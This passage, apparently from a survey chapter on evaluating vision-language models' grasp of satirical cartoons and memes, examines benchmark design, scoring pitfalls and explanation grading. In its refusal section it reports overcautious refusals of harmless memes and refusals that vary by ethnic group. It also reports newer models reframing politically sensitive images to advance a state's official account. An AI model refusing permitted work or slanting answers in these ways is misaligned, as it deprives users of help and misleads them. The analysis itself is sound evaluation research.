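The generator was Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model from Meta. It received a written description of the meme, the correct answer and the distractors that had already failed, with instructions to write new options that were opposite in meaning to the correct answer or irrelevant to it. For the plastic-plant cartoon, the loop might begin with a distractor about gun laws and end with one saying that the cartoon praises the politician for his reform. For questions about targets and actions, the program drew new distractors at random from other memes. The options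 for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) never changed.

Adversarial filtering can collect faulty questions along with hard ones. If the generator writes a distractor that is also a good answer, and Qwen2-VL picks it, the question counts as difficult and stays. Nguyen and colleagues guarded against this by having new annotators answer the questions without seeing the key, and discarded the 12% on which the annotator's answer differed from the key. They then removed questions that Llama could answer without any information about the meme.

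#### Does the filter handicap Qwen2-VL?

The researchers also tested Qwen2-VL, as one of six models, on questions that had been through a process that preserved its mistakes. Suppose two equally good models each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly but fail on different ones. If someone kept only the questions that the first model failed, it would score 0% on them, while the second might still score about 70%. MemeQA's procedure is milder, because it rewrites questions instead of dropping them and stops while Qwen2-VL can still answer some, but it still biases the results against Qwen2-VL.

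On the finished test, Qwen2-VL averaged 38.1% across the eleven types. It still outscored BLIP-2 (32.6%), InstructBLIP (27.1%) and LLaVA-1.5 (21.4%), the three models it had beaten when the researchers were choosing a discriminator. Any handicap to Qwen2-VL did not change the order of these four models.

The questions about actions are more suspicious. Qwen2-VL got 14.8% of them right, below the chance level of 25%, while LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 both got 22.7% and GPT-4o got 59.1%. Qwen2-VL did almost as badly on the action questions that the researchers had removed because Llama could answer them without the meme, scoring 17.6% against 50.0% for BLIP-2. Redrawing the distractors until the model failed would be expected to produce a score below chance. Unreadable answers made up less than 1.5% of the dataset, too few to explain the result. On sentiment, where the filter could not change the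 options, Qwen2-VL scored 43.8%, much like the other three small models.

So the filter probably handicapped Qwen2-VL, though nobody has measured by how much. GPT-4o averaged 59.6%, and some of its 21-point lead over Qwen2-VL may be an artefact of the filter. So may some of its lead over QVQ-72B (51.3%), which Alibaba built on a larger Qwen2-VL and which may make some of the same mistakes. A better design would use several unrelated models as discriminators, or leave the discriminator out of the ranking.

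Training Qwen2-VL on MemeQA's own questions raised its average to 69.8%. Some of that improvement may come from learning to recognize the machine-written distractors. The wording of the options did affect its answers. Annotators had often phrased correct background facts cautiously ("many believe"), while the distractors sounded confident, and the trained model tended to reject the cautious options even when they were right.

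### True-false statements

Instead of asking for the best of several readings, a benchmark can present statements about an image one by one and ask whether each is true. *MetaphorStar* uses this format for both training and testing. Its statements cover what is visible as well as what it means. For the plastic-plant cartoon, they might include these:

- The man is holding a watering can. (True)
- The plant in the pot is alive. (False)
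- The dying garden stands for things the politician has neglected. (True)
- The cartoonist admires the politician's patience. (False)

True-false statements are easier to write than a good multiple-choice question, because each false one only has to be plausible by itself. They can also locate a misunderstanding quite precisely. But guessing gets half of them right, and a model that recognizes what an image shows without understanding satire can do well on the statements about visual content.

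The test set has 50 images and 492 statements, almost ten per image. The paper does not state how it combines judgements on individual statements into a score. The scores suggest that an image counts only if the model judges every statement about it correctly. All 25 models in the main comparison have even-numbered percentages, as they would if each image were worth 2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0%, although random guessing would get about half of the individual statements right.

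If this is the rule, the format is very strict. A model guessing on ten statements would get all of them right about once in a thousand images, so chance is roughly 0.1%, not 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 58%, and MetaphorStar-32B, the largest of the models trained for the paper, scored 74%. With 9.84 statements per image and independent errors, these scores would correspond to judging about 95% and 97% of the individual statements correctly (0.58 and 0.74 to the power of 1/9.84). Errors probably cluster on difficult images, in which case the true shares are lower. A reader who mistook 58% for the share of correct judgements would still underestimate Gemini, thinking it barely better than chance.

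The 16-point gap between the two models is only eight images. If the models had been tested on separate sets of images, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points. An image-by-image comparison would probably narrow that margin, but the paper does not give the results needed.

The multiple-choice test used another set of 50 images. MetaphorStar-32B scored 78% and Gemini 3 Pro 76%, a difference of one image. The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 78% (39 out of 50) is 65% to 87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, also scored 78% with reasoning switched on, although the paper describes its own model as the state of the art on multiple-choice questions.

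The MetaphorStar models had another advantage on the true-false test, because GPT-4.1 had written both the test statements and their training statements from II-Bench's images. Training the 7B version on the full training set instead of a small part of it raised its true-false score from 70% to 84%, but its multiple-choice score stayed at 74%. The extra training seems to have made the model better at judging GPT-4.1's statements without making it better at choosing an image's meaning.

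The training and test images may also overlap. The paper describes the two sets as strictly separate, but it says II-Bench has 1,434 images, which is actually the number of questions. If the researchers treated each question as a separate image when they divided the data, a picture with two or three questions could have ended up in both sets.

### Reading the model's answer

A vision-language model answers a multiple-choice question in text, so a program has to find the chosen option in the reply, a step called answer extraction. The prompt usually specifies a fixed form for the answer, such as a single letter, and the program searches the reply for that form and compares the result with the answer key. The search fails if the model refuses to answer, gives two letters, or writes out the content of an option without its letter.

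Benchmarks score unreadable answers differently. Liu et al. and Nguyen et al. count them as wrong, while Liang et al. replace each one with a random choice. If a share *u* of a model's answers is unreadable and a share *a* of the rest is correct, the model scores (1 − *u*)*a* under the first rule and (1 − *u*)*a* + *u*/*n* under the second, where *n* is the number of options. With four options, 16% unreadable answers and 70% accuracy on the rest, the score is 58.8% under the first rule and 62.8% under the second, both below the model's 70% accuracy on readable answers.

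Whether a model names exactly one option matters most when researchers ask it to reason before it answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. On II-Bench, this method lowered the score of LLaVA-1.6-34B from 73.8% to 60.0% and that of BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL from 57.8% to 42.5%. When Liu and colleagues checked the outputs by hand, they found that many models gave an analysis without naming an option, or named several, so the lower scores do not necessarily show that reasoning makes models worse at interpreting images.

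The reported increase in unreadable responses for the BLIP-2 model is 15.8%. If that is a share of all its answers, and if it would otherwise have got the usual 57.8% of those unreadable answers right, the failures account for about 9 of the 15 points it lost. The other 6 need a different explanation, such as worse reasoning. GPT-4o, which is better at following instructions, gained 3 points from the same prompt. Extraction was a minor problem for the stronger models even in 2024. In a sample of GPT-4V's errors, extraction failures made up 1% and refusals 4%.

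Counting unreadable answers as wrong can also push a score below chance. A model that gave unreadable answers to 37% of DeepEval's four-option questions and guessed at random on the rest would score 15.8%, the same as InstructBLIP-13B's score on meaning. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they handled unreadable answers, so the score could reflect misleading distractors, bad formatting or both.

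A strict format can also hurt a model by leaving it no room to reason. Nguyen and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens (word fragments), which is plenty for a letter and helps explain why so few answers were unreadable. But Alibaba designed QVQ-72B to reason at length before it answers, and it couldn't do so if the limit applied to it. In MetaphorStar's training, half of the reward was for correct answers and half for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Some of its lead over untrained models may therefore come from better formatting, especially if a single unreadable judgement lost the model all credit for an image.

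## Asking a model to label the device, the target and the stance

A labelling task asks a model to sort images into fixed categories, such as satirical and not satirical. Researchers don't have to write distractors for each image, so they can easily test thousands. A binary task has two labels, while a multi-label task has several and lets any number of them apply, which suits images that combine devices.

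Reasonable labels for the plastic-plant cartoon would be "satirical" for its purpose, "metaphor" and "irony" for its devices, "the politician" for its target and "against" for its stance. A model could correctly answer "metaphor" and "irony" but attribute the withering garden to citizens who have stopped caring for their country, and so name the voters as the target. It would get full marks for the devices despite being wrong about whom the cartoon attacks. Another model might guess "the politician" and "against" just because most editorial cartoons criticise politicians.

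*Towards Faithful Reasoning in Comics for Small MLLMs* (2026) lists "satirical target confusion" as one of three typical failures of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model. In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with memes about suicide. Models tended to underestimate how serious the suicidal intent was, especially when a meme expressed it figuratively. This happened even when they had identified the figurative language correctly.

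### What each label asks

What a model is asked to label as satire depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. *CaRGo-T* (2026), a method for improving models' understanding of humour, tests satire detection on Nandy and colleagues' two-panel drawings. Its prompt states that the two halves might make no sense together or might be extremely funny, and instructs the model to answer "Y" only if they are "EXTREMELY funny". A model that followed this literally would reject a bitter drawing that is satirical but not very funny.

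Targets are hard to score because an image can support several names for the same target. "The politician", "the government" and "politicians who prefer publicity to results" are all defensible for the plastic-plant cartoon. A fixed list of targets makes marking easy, but it has to allow several correct options, as MemeQA's questions do.

A stance label means little without a specified target. The plastic-plant cartoon is against the politician but sympathetic to the neglected public services. In the data used by *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025), 68% of the examples about Russia in its war with Ukraine are against Russia, while 60% of those about Ukraine are in favour of Ukraine. A model that detected only an angry tone would do well on the Russia examples and badly on the Ukraine ones.

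The person who posts an image may also take a different stance from its creator. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance*, labelled 1,184 Reddit memes by whether their creators seemed convinced that climate change is real, sceptical, or neither. They labelled 83.5% of the memes from the forum TheRightCantMeme as sceptical. Users of that forum repost right-wing memes to mock them, so the label matches the creator's stance but not that of many people who shared the meme.

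### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

For a yes-or-no label, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct "yes", a false positive (FP) is a wrong "yes", a true negative (TN) is a correct "no", and a false negative (FN) is a wrong "no". Researchers combine the counts into four common scores:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
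- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds: TP / (TP + FN).
- F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either of them is low: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. For *ArPoMeme*, Zaghouani, Attia and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,300 Arabic political memes from Facebook and tested three models on 549 of them. One question was whether a meme calls for action against a group, such as a boycott. Roughly 19 of the test memes (about 3.4%) do.

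| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 100% | 6.6% |
| AIN | 91.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 96.6% | none | 0% | 0% |

Llama answered "yes" to everything, so it found every call to action and was wrong about all the other memes. AIN looks far better by accuracy, but it found none of the 19 and wrongly flagged about 27 others. A program that always answered "no" would beat all three models without looking at a single meme. (Its precision is undefined because it never answers "yes", though researchers often record it as zero.)

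The models' explanations for their wrong answers suggest that they look for explicit commands and miss indirect appeals. But 19 positives are too few to measure recall well. A model that finds 10% of such memes on average would still miss all 19 about one time in seven (0.9¹⁹ = 0.135).

F1 avoids this problem, but a program that always answers "yes" can still get a high F1 when many of the images are positive. If a share *p* of the images are positive, its precision is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). This is under 7% for calls to action, but 51.1% for hostility towards a group, which appears in 34.3% of the ArPoMeme test memes. Llama got exactly 51.1% by calling every meme hostile. AIN got 54.3% and Qwen3-VL 58.4%, only 3.2 and 7.3 points higher. Many of the errors came from mistaking criticism for hostility, even in satirical memes.

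With more than two labels, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On the climate memes, a program that always answered "convinced" would be right 80.9% of the time. Its F1 would be 89.4% for "convinced" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 would be only 29.8%. LLaVA-1.6, a small open model, had a lower accuracy (77.3%) but a higher macro-F1 (39.1%) because it recognised some of the less common stances. When the researchers also gave it a human-written caption stating each meme's message, its accuracy rose to 86.6% and its macro-F1 to 56.7%, so many of its mistakes probably came from misunderstanding the meme.

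### Eight models on three sets of memes

*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Aya-Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families on labelling devices in three existing datasets. FigMemes consists of political memes from the message board 4chan, labelled for six devices, and 495 of its 1,542 test memes have none of the six. Memotion 2 is labelled for sarcasm and MET-Meme for metaphor. Each prompt in the binary tasks defined one device and asked whether the input contained it.

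The largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had the best average F1 across the binary tasks, at 64.8%. Zhou and colleagues do not give the score for always answering "yes", but the formula above gives it. For FigMemes, the table uses only the 495 memes without a device as negatives, as they did.

| Task | F1 for always "yes" | F1 of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (Memotion 2) | 63.4% | 62.6–63.5% |
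| Metaphor (MET-Meme) | 66.7% | 66.7–70.9% |
| Irony (FigMemes) | 56.4% | 52.6–69.8% |
| Metaphor (FigMemes) | 53.6% | 9.1–64.3% |
| Contrast (FigMemes) | 40.9% | 56.7–78.0% |

None of the models did noticeably better on sarcasm than a program that calls every meme sarcastic. The models were probably answering "yes" almost every time. The results for contrast, and for irony in the better models, are stronger evidence of ability.

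The two metaphor rows also show that a device score may transfer poorly from one dataset to another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best score of all eight models on MET-Meme's metaphors (70.9%) and the worst on FigMemes' (9.1%). These scores imply that it found more than half of the metaphors in MET-Meme and at most about one in eight in FigMemes. The datasets' memes come from different places, and different annotators decided what counted as a metaphor.

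In the multi-label task, the models considered all six FigMemes devices at once. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a recall of 82.1% but a precision of 28.2%, for an F1 of 42.0%. It therefore assigned about 2.7 devices per meme, while the answer key averages 0.93. Its accuracy over the individual labels was 64.7%, whereas always answering "no" would have scored about 84%.

The 495 memes with no device are the clearest test of this habit. The largest model in each family correctly left very few of them unlabelled and gave most of them one to three devices. Models made a similar mistake with a Memotion 2 meme that shows a determined-looking baby with the words "Planning Like A Boss", which the annotators considered motivational. Gemma-12B labelled it sarcastic on the grounds that planning is often chaotic. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also labelled it sarcastic, but then wrote an explanation that said it contained no sarcasm.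 Some of the models' other "wrong" labels were defensible, since readers also disagree about irony, but such disagreement can hardly explain errors on nearly all of the 495 memes.

Newer models have scored higher on some devices. In FigSIM, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 86.7% for irony, 65.9% for metaphor and 58.0% for puns. Chen and colleagues suggest that irony scored highest partly because most of their memes are ironic. The model's macro-F1, which weights the three devices equally, was 70.2%, but its weighted F1, which counts common labels more heavily, was 80.7%. The weighted figure alone would overstate how well the model recognises metaphors and puns.

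### Removing the text or the image

Zhou and colleagues also gave the models only half of each meme. To remove the text, they used software to erase the words and fill in the background. To remove the image, they supplied the words alone. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

| | Full meme | Text removed | Image removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (FigMemes) | 65.4% | 23.0% | 61.8% |
| Sarcasm (Memotion 2) | 62.8% | 42.9% | 60.3% |
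| Metaphor (FigMemes) | 61.8% | 41.6% | 30.5% |
| Metaphor (MET-Meme) | 70.6% | 50.5% | 55.6% |
| Anthropomorphism (FigMemes) | 54.1% | 55.2% | 16.9% |

Removing the text hurt irony detection much more than removing the image did in all eight models. Metaphor detection usually got worse with either change, which fits the idea that many memes show one half of a metaphor and name the other. The main exception was Gemma-4B, whose score on FigMemes' metaphors rose slightly without the text.

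Zhou and colleagues contradict themselves about whether irony depends more on a meme's image or its text. They describe it as depending more on the image in their introduction and one passage of their results, but their tables and conclusion support the text. The tables are more believable. If their column labels were swapped, models would be much better at detecting anthropomorphism, such as an animal behaving like a person, from a meme's words than from its picture, which seems unlikely.

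F1 may fall because a model answers "yes" less often when the input no longer looks like a meme, not because it has lost information it needs to understand the meme. In the multi-label task, removing the text cut Qwen2.5-VL-72B's recall from 82.1% to 54.3% but raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 71.9%. Removing the image instead cut recall to 45.2% and raised accuracy to 74.3%. The model also correctly classified more of the memes that use no device when it had only the text or only the image.

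The result for irony may not extend to cartoons, because every meme in the test had words on it, and the joke in a meme is often in the caption. Without the word "reform", the plastic-plant cartoon would still show a man carefully watering plastic while a garden dies.

### Scoring refusals

Models sometimes decline to label images that show politicians, hateful messages or other sensitive subjects. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 political cartoons and labels 56 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 80% if the refusals are left out and 56% if they count as wrong. Neither figure is enough by itself. If the 30 refused cartoons are the ones that show real leaders, the 80% applies only to cartoons about generic politicians. But counting refusals as wrong treats them as failures to understand.

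Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked an OpenAI model to identify hateful memes. It refused 144 of the 487 memes for which they had usable results, or 30%. They left the refusals out of their main scores, but in an appendix they counted each one as an answer of "hateful". That makes some sense for a content filter, which blocks the meme either way. As a measure of understanding, though, this scoring credits the model for refusing a hateful meme it may not have understood and penalises it for refusing a harmless one.

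To find out what had caused the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the 144 images again without the accompanying text. The model refused 72 of them, including a common meme format with a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio. The researchers attribute the other 72 refusals to the text, but they did not test the text alone, so the combination of image and text could have been responsible. When the model did answer, it sometimes mistook satire for hate, as with a meme mocking "white guilt".

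Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions about people of different ethnic groups, Qwen2-VL refused 35% of questions about Black people and 51% of those about Asian people. Four of the other five models refused at most 2.2% for any group. Leaving out refusals would therefore mean scoring Qwen2-VL on a different mix of images from most of the other models.

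A refusal is sometimes the best answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests models on questions that cannot be answered from the image, and it separates refusals that identify the missing evidence from other refusals. It also flags replies that both refuse and attempt an answer. For a cartoon benchmark, the most informative report would give the refusal rate for each kind of target, along with the score with and without refusals.

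### From refusal to reframing

A model can also answer a political question fluently but misstate the image's point. If the politician in the plastic-plant cartoon were a real leader, a model might describe a devoted official patiently nurturing reform in difficult times. That answer would name the right person but reverse the cartoon's stance, and counting refusals would not detect this error.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for such answers in nine open models, seven of them from China. They used photographs of subjects that are politically sensitive in China, altered versions of some images, and questions that named the subject without showing it. They asked everything in Chinese and English and collected 21,708 responses. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, marked refusal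 separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the government's official account. Examples include calling the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 a military parade and calling a detention facility a vocational training centre.

Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, this reframing became much more common while refusals became rarer overall:

| | Refusal | Reframing |
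|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals would make the newest model look more open than the oldest. Searching for typical phrases would not help much, since Yang and colleagues found that a keyword search caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of reframed answers.

The true rates of reframing may be higher. In a sample of 200 responses, Claude flagged only 44% of the cases that at least two of three human experts identified, although at least two experts agreed with 86% of the cases it flagged. The experts also often disagreed with one another about this label.

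The trend across generations is less certain than it looks in the table. The rise in reframing was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.083), but that is the smallest value a two-sided test of order can give with only four models. The models also differ in size and architecture. The newest model's answers are about four times as long as the oldest's, which gives a judge more chances to find a slanted sentence.

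A model could also reframe a cartoon because it misread the image. If it mistakes the plastic plant for a real one, for example, it might praise the politician. A tester could check for this by showing the model the same drawing with politicians from different countries and seeing whether the stance changes. Yang and colleagues made a looser comparison, between sensitive photographs and politically related ones that the authorities accept. The Chinese models reframed 18.4% of their answers about the sensitive photographs and 3.5% of their answers about the others, so a general tendency to misdescribe pictures probably doesn't explain all of the reframing.

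The models were also much more likely to reframe a subject when the question named it (36.5%) than when they saw only a photograph of it (9.8%). The photograph may have kept some answers closer to the facts. The lower rate could also come from failures of recognition, because a model that doesn't recognise a dissident can't repeat the official account of him.

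## Asking for an explanation and grading it

A model can correctly label a cartoon "against the politician" by luck, but is much less likely to write a correct explanation that way. Explanations are also much harder to grade. A program can compare a letter or a label with the answer key, but a correct explanation can be worded in many ways, and a wrong one can be just as well written.

### Adequate and fluent explanations

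An explanation of an image's non-literal meaning is adequate if it names the details the meaning depends on, supplies the background a reader needs, shows how these lead to the point, and gets the target and stance right. It also can't rely on things that aren't in the image. A fluent explanation is one that reads well, which nearly everything a recent model writes does. Here are three fluent answers to the question of what the plastic-plant cartoon means:

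- (a) The politician waters a plastic plant labelled "reform" while a living garden dies behind him. Watering plastic achieves nothing, so the cartoon accuses him of making a show of reform and neglecting the problems that need him.
- (b) This thought-provoking cartoon uses contrast and symbolism to comment on politics and on the gap between appearance and reality.
- (c) The cartoon praises patient leadership. Thanks to the politician's daily care, the reform has taken root, while the withered garden shows what his predecessors left behind.

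Only (a) is adequate. Answer (b) contains no false statement, but it would fit thousands of other cartoons. Checking for this is a good quick test for vagueness. Answer (c) is more likely to mislead a grader because it is specific and consistent, and it accounts for the man, the plant and the garden. It is wrong only because the plant is plastic, so a grader who doesn't check the leaves might give it full marks.

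Liang and colleagues' survey draws a related distinction between descriptive explanations, which put the visible cues into words or paraphrase the joke, and mechanism-grounded ones, which identify the particular conflict, analogy or target that produces the effect. "A man waters a plant while his garden dies, which is ironic" is a descriptive explanation. It is correct, but its author may not have understood what the cartoon is about.

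### Detecting, explaining and completing satire

Nandy and colleagues tested explanation alongside two easier tasks. They started with 283 satirical two-panel drawings from a single account on X. Students described each panel and wrote an overall description that contained the punchline and served as the reference explanation. The image generator DALL-E 3 then redrew every panel from its description, once as a flat stick figure and once as a three-dimensional one. The researchers combined the original and redrawn panels to make eight more versions of each drawing. The dataset's 2,547 images are therefore 283 jokes in nine versions each, so scores on it are less precise than the number of images suggests.

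A graduate student decided which of the new versions were still satirical. All 1,463 non-satirical images in the dataset are redrawings that the student rejected, presumably because the joke no longer came across. So the detection task mostly tests whether a model can tell when a joke fails to come across, not whether it can tell satire from ordinary pictures.

The detection results are also weaker than they look. Kosmos-2, a small Microsoft model, had the highest F1, at 59.71%, but it almost certainly called every image satirical. Because 42.56% of the images are satirical, answering "yes" every time gives an accuracy of 42.56% and an F1 of 59.71%, exactly the scores Kosmos-2 got. Nandy and colleagues instead attribute its F1 to its ability to link words to parts of an image.

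In the completion task, a model gets one original panel and chooses the other from two stick-figure drawings, one flat and one three-dimensional. The wrong option appears to be a failed drawing of the same scene, so the model has to identify which drawing preserves the joke. Google's Gemini scored highest, with 61.8% on 150 items. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so Gemini probably did better than guessing, but not by much.

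The explanation task covered the 1,084 satirical images. One drawing shows a ticket for a seat at the left end of a row, and a spectator who came in from the right squeezing past everyone to reach it. GPT-4's explanation was plausible for a joke about theatre seats, but it described a pole that isn't in the drawing. According to GPT-4, the ticket holder had found the pole blocking the view, and the drawing exaggerated this common frustration.

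Graders can also be too generous. Another drawing shows a TikTok expert with far more microphones than experts in other subjects have. The reference explanation is that society treats TikTok expertise as more important than knowledge. GPT-4 wrote that people with less expertise sometimes present themselves as more knowledgeable, and Nandy and colleagues called this close to correct. But GPT-4 described a fault in the speaker, when the drawing's target is the people who supply the microphones.

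The researchers also collected 119 real photographs with the same kind of contrast. GPT-4 recognised 93% of them as satirical but correctly explained only 46%. Gemini recognised 81% and explained 19%. All the photographs were satirical, so a model that usually answers "yes" would score well on recognition. The explanations are therefore much better evidence of understanding.

### Judging a claim and giving the reason

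*Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents V-FLUTE, a dataset that pairs images with captions. The model decides whether the image supports the caption (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction), then explains its decision. The plastic-plant cartoon would support "The politician's reform is only for show" and contradict "The politician's reform is flourishing". A model that took the plant for a real one would probably get both wrong, and its explanation would reveal that mistake.

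The 6,027 items come from five earlier datasets and cover metaphors, similes, idioms, sarcasm and humour. Language models drafted most of the explanations, and three experts in figurative language corrected them. The experts changed about 7% of the drafts for photographs paired with figurative phrases, 35% for memes and 65% for generated images of metaphors. The drafting models evidently had more trouble when the non-literal meaning was in the picture. For the memes, GPT-4 wrote the captions as well as the explanations, so the experts were mainly checking its interpretations. A reviewer who starts from a plausible draft may accept a reading they wouldn't have come up with themselves.

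### Comparing words and embeddings

The cheapest way to grade an explanation is to measure how similar it is to the reference. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose the reference is "The politician tends a reform that is only for show and neglects what needs him", which has 15 words. Two models answer in 12 words each:

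- "He pours his energy into a sham while the country falls apart."
- "The politician tends a reform that is sorely needed and neglects nothing."

The first answer is right, but the longest word sequence it shares with the reference is a single word, so it scores 2/27, or 0.07. The second reverses the cartoon's stance but scores 18/27, or 0.67. BLEU and METEOR, two other measures of word overlap, have a similar weakness, although METEOR can give credit for synonyms.

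BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. It matches every word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "sham" can get some credit for "only for show". But an explanation that reverses the stance may differ by only a few words, and unrelated explanations of the same picture still share most of their vocabulary, so both can score well. The scores also fall in a narrow range, with the models' averages running from 0.81 to 0.87 on the original drawings in Nandy and colleagues' dataset. MiniGPT4, whose reply to the drawing with the microphones was a question mark and a fragment of formatting code, averaged 0.81.

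In *SatireDecoder*, Jiang, Xue and colleagues directly compare automatic scores with human judgements of explanations of Nandy and colleagues' drawings. The automatic score is the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore, and the human figures come from three people who judged 100 images.

| | Automatic score | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.306 | 58% |
| Kosmos-2 | 0.319 | 15% |
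| LLaVA-7B | 0.319 | 26% |
| Gemini | 0.322 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.336 | 61% |

Kosmos-2 scored higher than GPT-4 on the automatic metric, even though people found GPT-4 correct almost four times as often. Length may be part of the reason, since people thought only 32% of GPT-4's answers had an appropriate length, and extra words that aren't in the reference tend to lower an overlap score.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order a set of models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Across the nine unmodified models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the correlation between the automatic score and human ratings of correctness works out at about 0.33. The automatic score is therefore a poor way to rank different models, although it did rise along with the human ratings when Jiang and colleagues added their own method to a model.

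People also judged GPT-4's answers correct more often than faithful to the image (58% against 45%). Some answers therefore got the point right but described things that weren't in the image, which a single similarity score can't show.

V-FLUTE sets a minimum similarity between a model's explanation and the reference. Its explanation score averages BERTScore with BLEURT, a measure trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. Saakyan and colleagues calculated the F1 for the labels, then recalculated it with every answer counted as wrong if its explanation scored below 60 out of 100. GPT-4's F1 fell from 64.0% to 38.6%.

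The hurdle reduces the credit for lucky guesses, but a model can clear it by imitating the reference explanations. Giving GPT-4 five example items first raised its ordinary F1 by 5 points and its F1 with the hurdle by 11, perhaps because the examples showed it how the references were phrased. Saakyan and colleagues also trained a LLaVA model on V-FLUTE with a white square in place of every image, so it can't have learned to interpret the pictures in the test. It still scored 39.4% with the hurdle, slightly more than GPT-4 had scored with the images and no examples.

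All these measures also have a problem when an image supports more than one reading. One person might explain the plastic-plant cartoon as an attack on politics as publicity, another as a complaint about neglected public services. Both are right, but the reference explanation may emphasise only one. Liang and colleagues recommend grading free-form answers against a rubric with separate criteria, such as the target and the cultural background. They also recommend rewarding plausible new readings and penalising unsupported ones.

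### Grading with a checklist

MemeBench, by Wang and colleagues, is an unusually detailed version of this idea. Its grading works as follows:

1. A person familiar with anime, games and internet memes writes a reference explanation for each meme. A single annotator wrote the explanations for all 1,500 candidates.
2. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model, sorts each explanation into visual clues, identities, knowledge and reasoning, with a checklist of one to four yes-or-no entries for each part. Automatic checks and selective human review removed 247 memes.
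3. The model under test sees the meme and a prompt that asks for the same four things.
4. Two model judges, Gemini-3.1-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, separately compare the answer with the annotation. They don't get the name of the model that wrote it. Each judge passes a part only if the answer satisfies every entry in it.
5. The answer succeeds only if both judges pass all four parts.

If *V*, *I*, *K* and *R* are 1 for each part that both judges pass and 0 otherwise, then

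Success = *V* × *I* × *K* × *R*

This standard is demanding because each meme has about 12 entries. A model that satisfied each entry 95% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on only 54% of the memes (0.95¹²). The leading model's 60% success rate therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstood the other 40% of memes.

The reason for requiring two judges to agree is that each is sometimes too lenient. To check them, two people applied the same checklists to 150 answers from various models. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on a share *p*ₒ of answers and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then

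κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On overall success, the two people had a kappa of 0.84 with each other. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The combined judges had a kappa of 0.81 with those labels, compared with 0.78 for Gemini alone and 0.74 for GPT-5.1 alone.

These differences are small. If half of the answers passed, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappas of 0.81 and 0.84 would mean about 14 and 12 disagreements in 150 answers. The margin of error on 0.81 would be roughly ±0.09, so the sample is too small to show that two judges are better than Gemini alone. The comparison also slightly favours the judges, because the final labels should contain fewer mistakes than either person's first attempt.

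The judges apply the checklists almost as consistently as people do, which is a big improvement on measures that ranked Kosmos-2 above GPT-4. But the people and the judges worked from the same checklists, so their agreement can't show that the checklists are right.

### One checklist, entry by entry

One Chinese meme in MemeBench shows a hamster in front of a log cabin, pointing ahead with one paw and holding a crudely drawn trident in the other. The caption is "I am here to help you". The joke refers to the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, in which a rat-like demon called Huangfeng Dasheng arrives during a fight with a giant beetle and shouts this line.

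Suppose a model answers: "A hamster with a badly drawn trident points forward outside a cabin and announces that it has come to help. This is the famous line of the trident-wielding rat demon who joins the player in a boss fight in *Black Myth: Wukong*. The joke is that a harmless pet is making a mighty warrior's entrance." A checklist that followed the meme's annotation closely would grade it like this:

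| Part | What the answer must contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visual clues | The pointing hamster, the crude trident and the caption | Pass |
| Identities | Huangfeng Dasheng, from *Black Myth: Wukong* | Fail |
| Knowledge | The game adapts *Journey to the West*; the demon is rat-like and fights with a trident; he comes to help and shouts the line; players often quote it | Fail |
| Reasoning | The quotation and trident point to the demon's entrance, and the humour lies in the contrast with a cute hamster | Pass |

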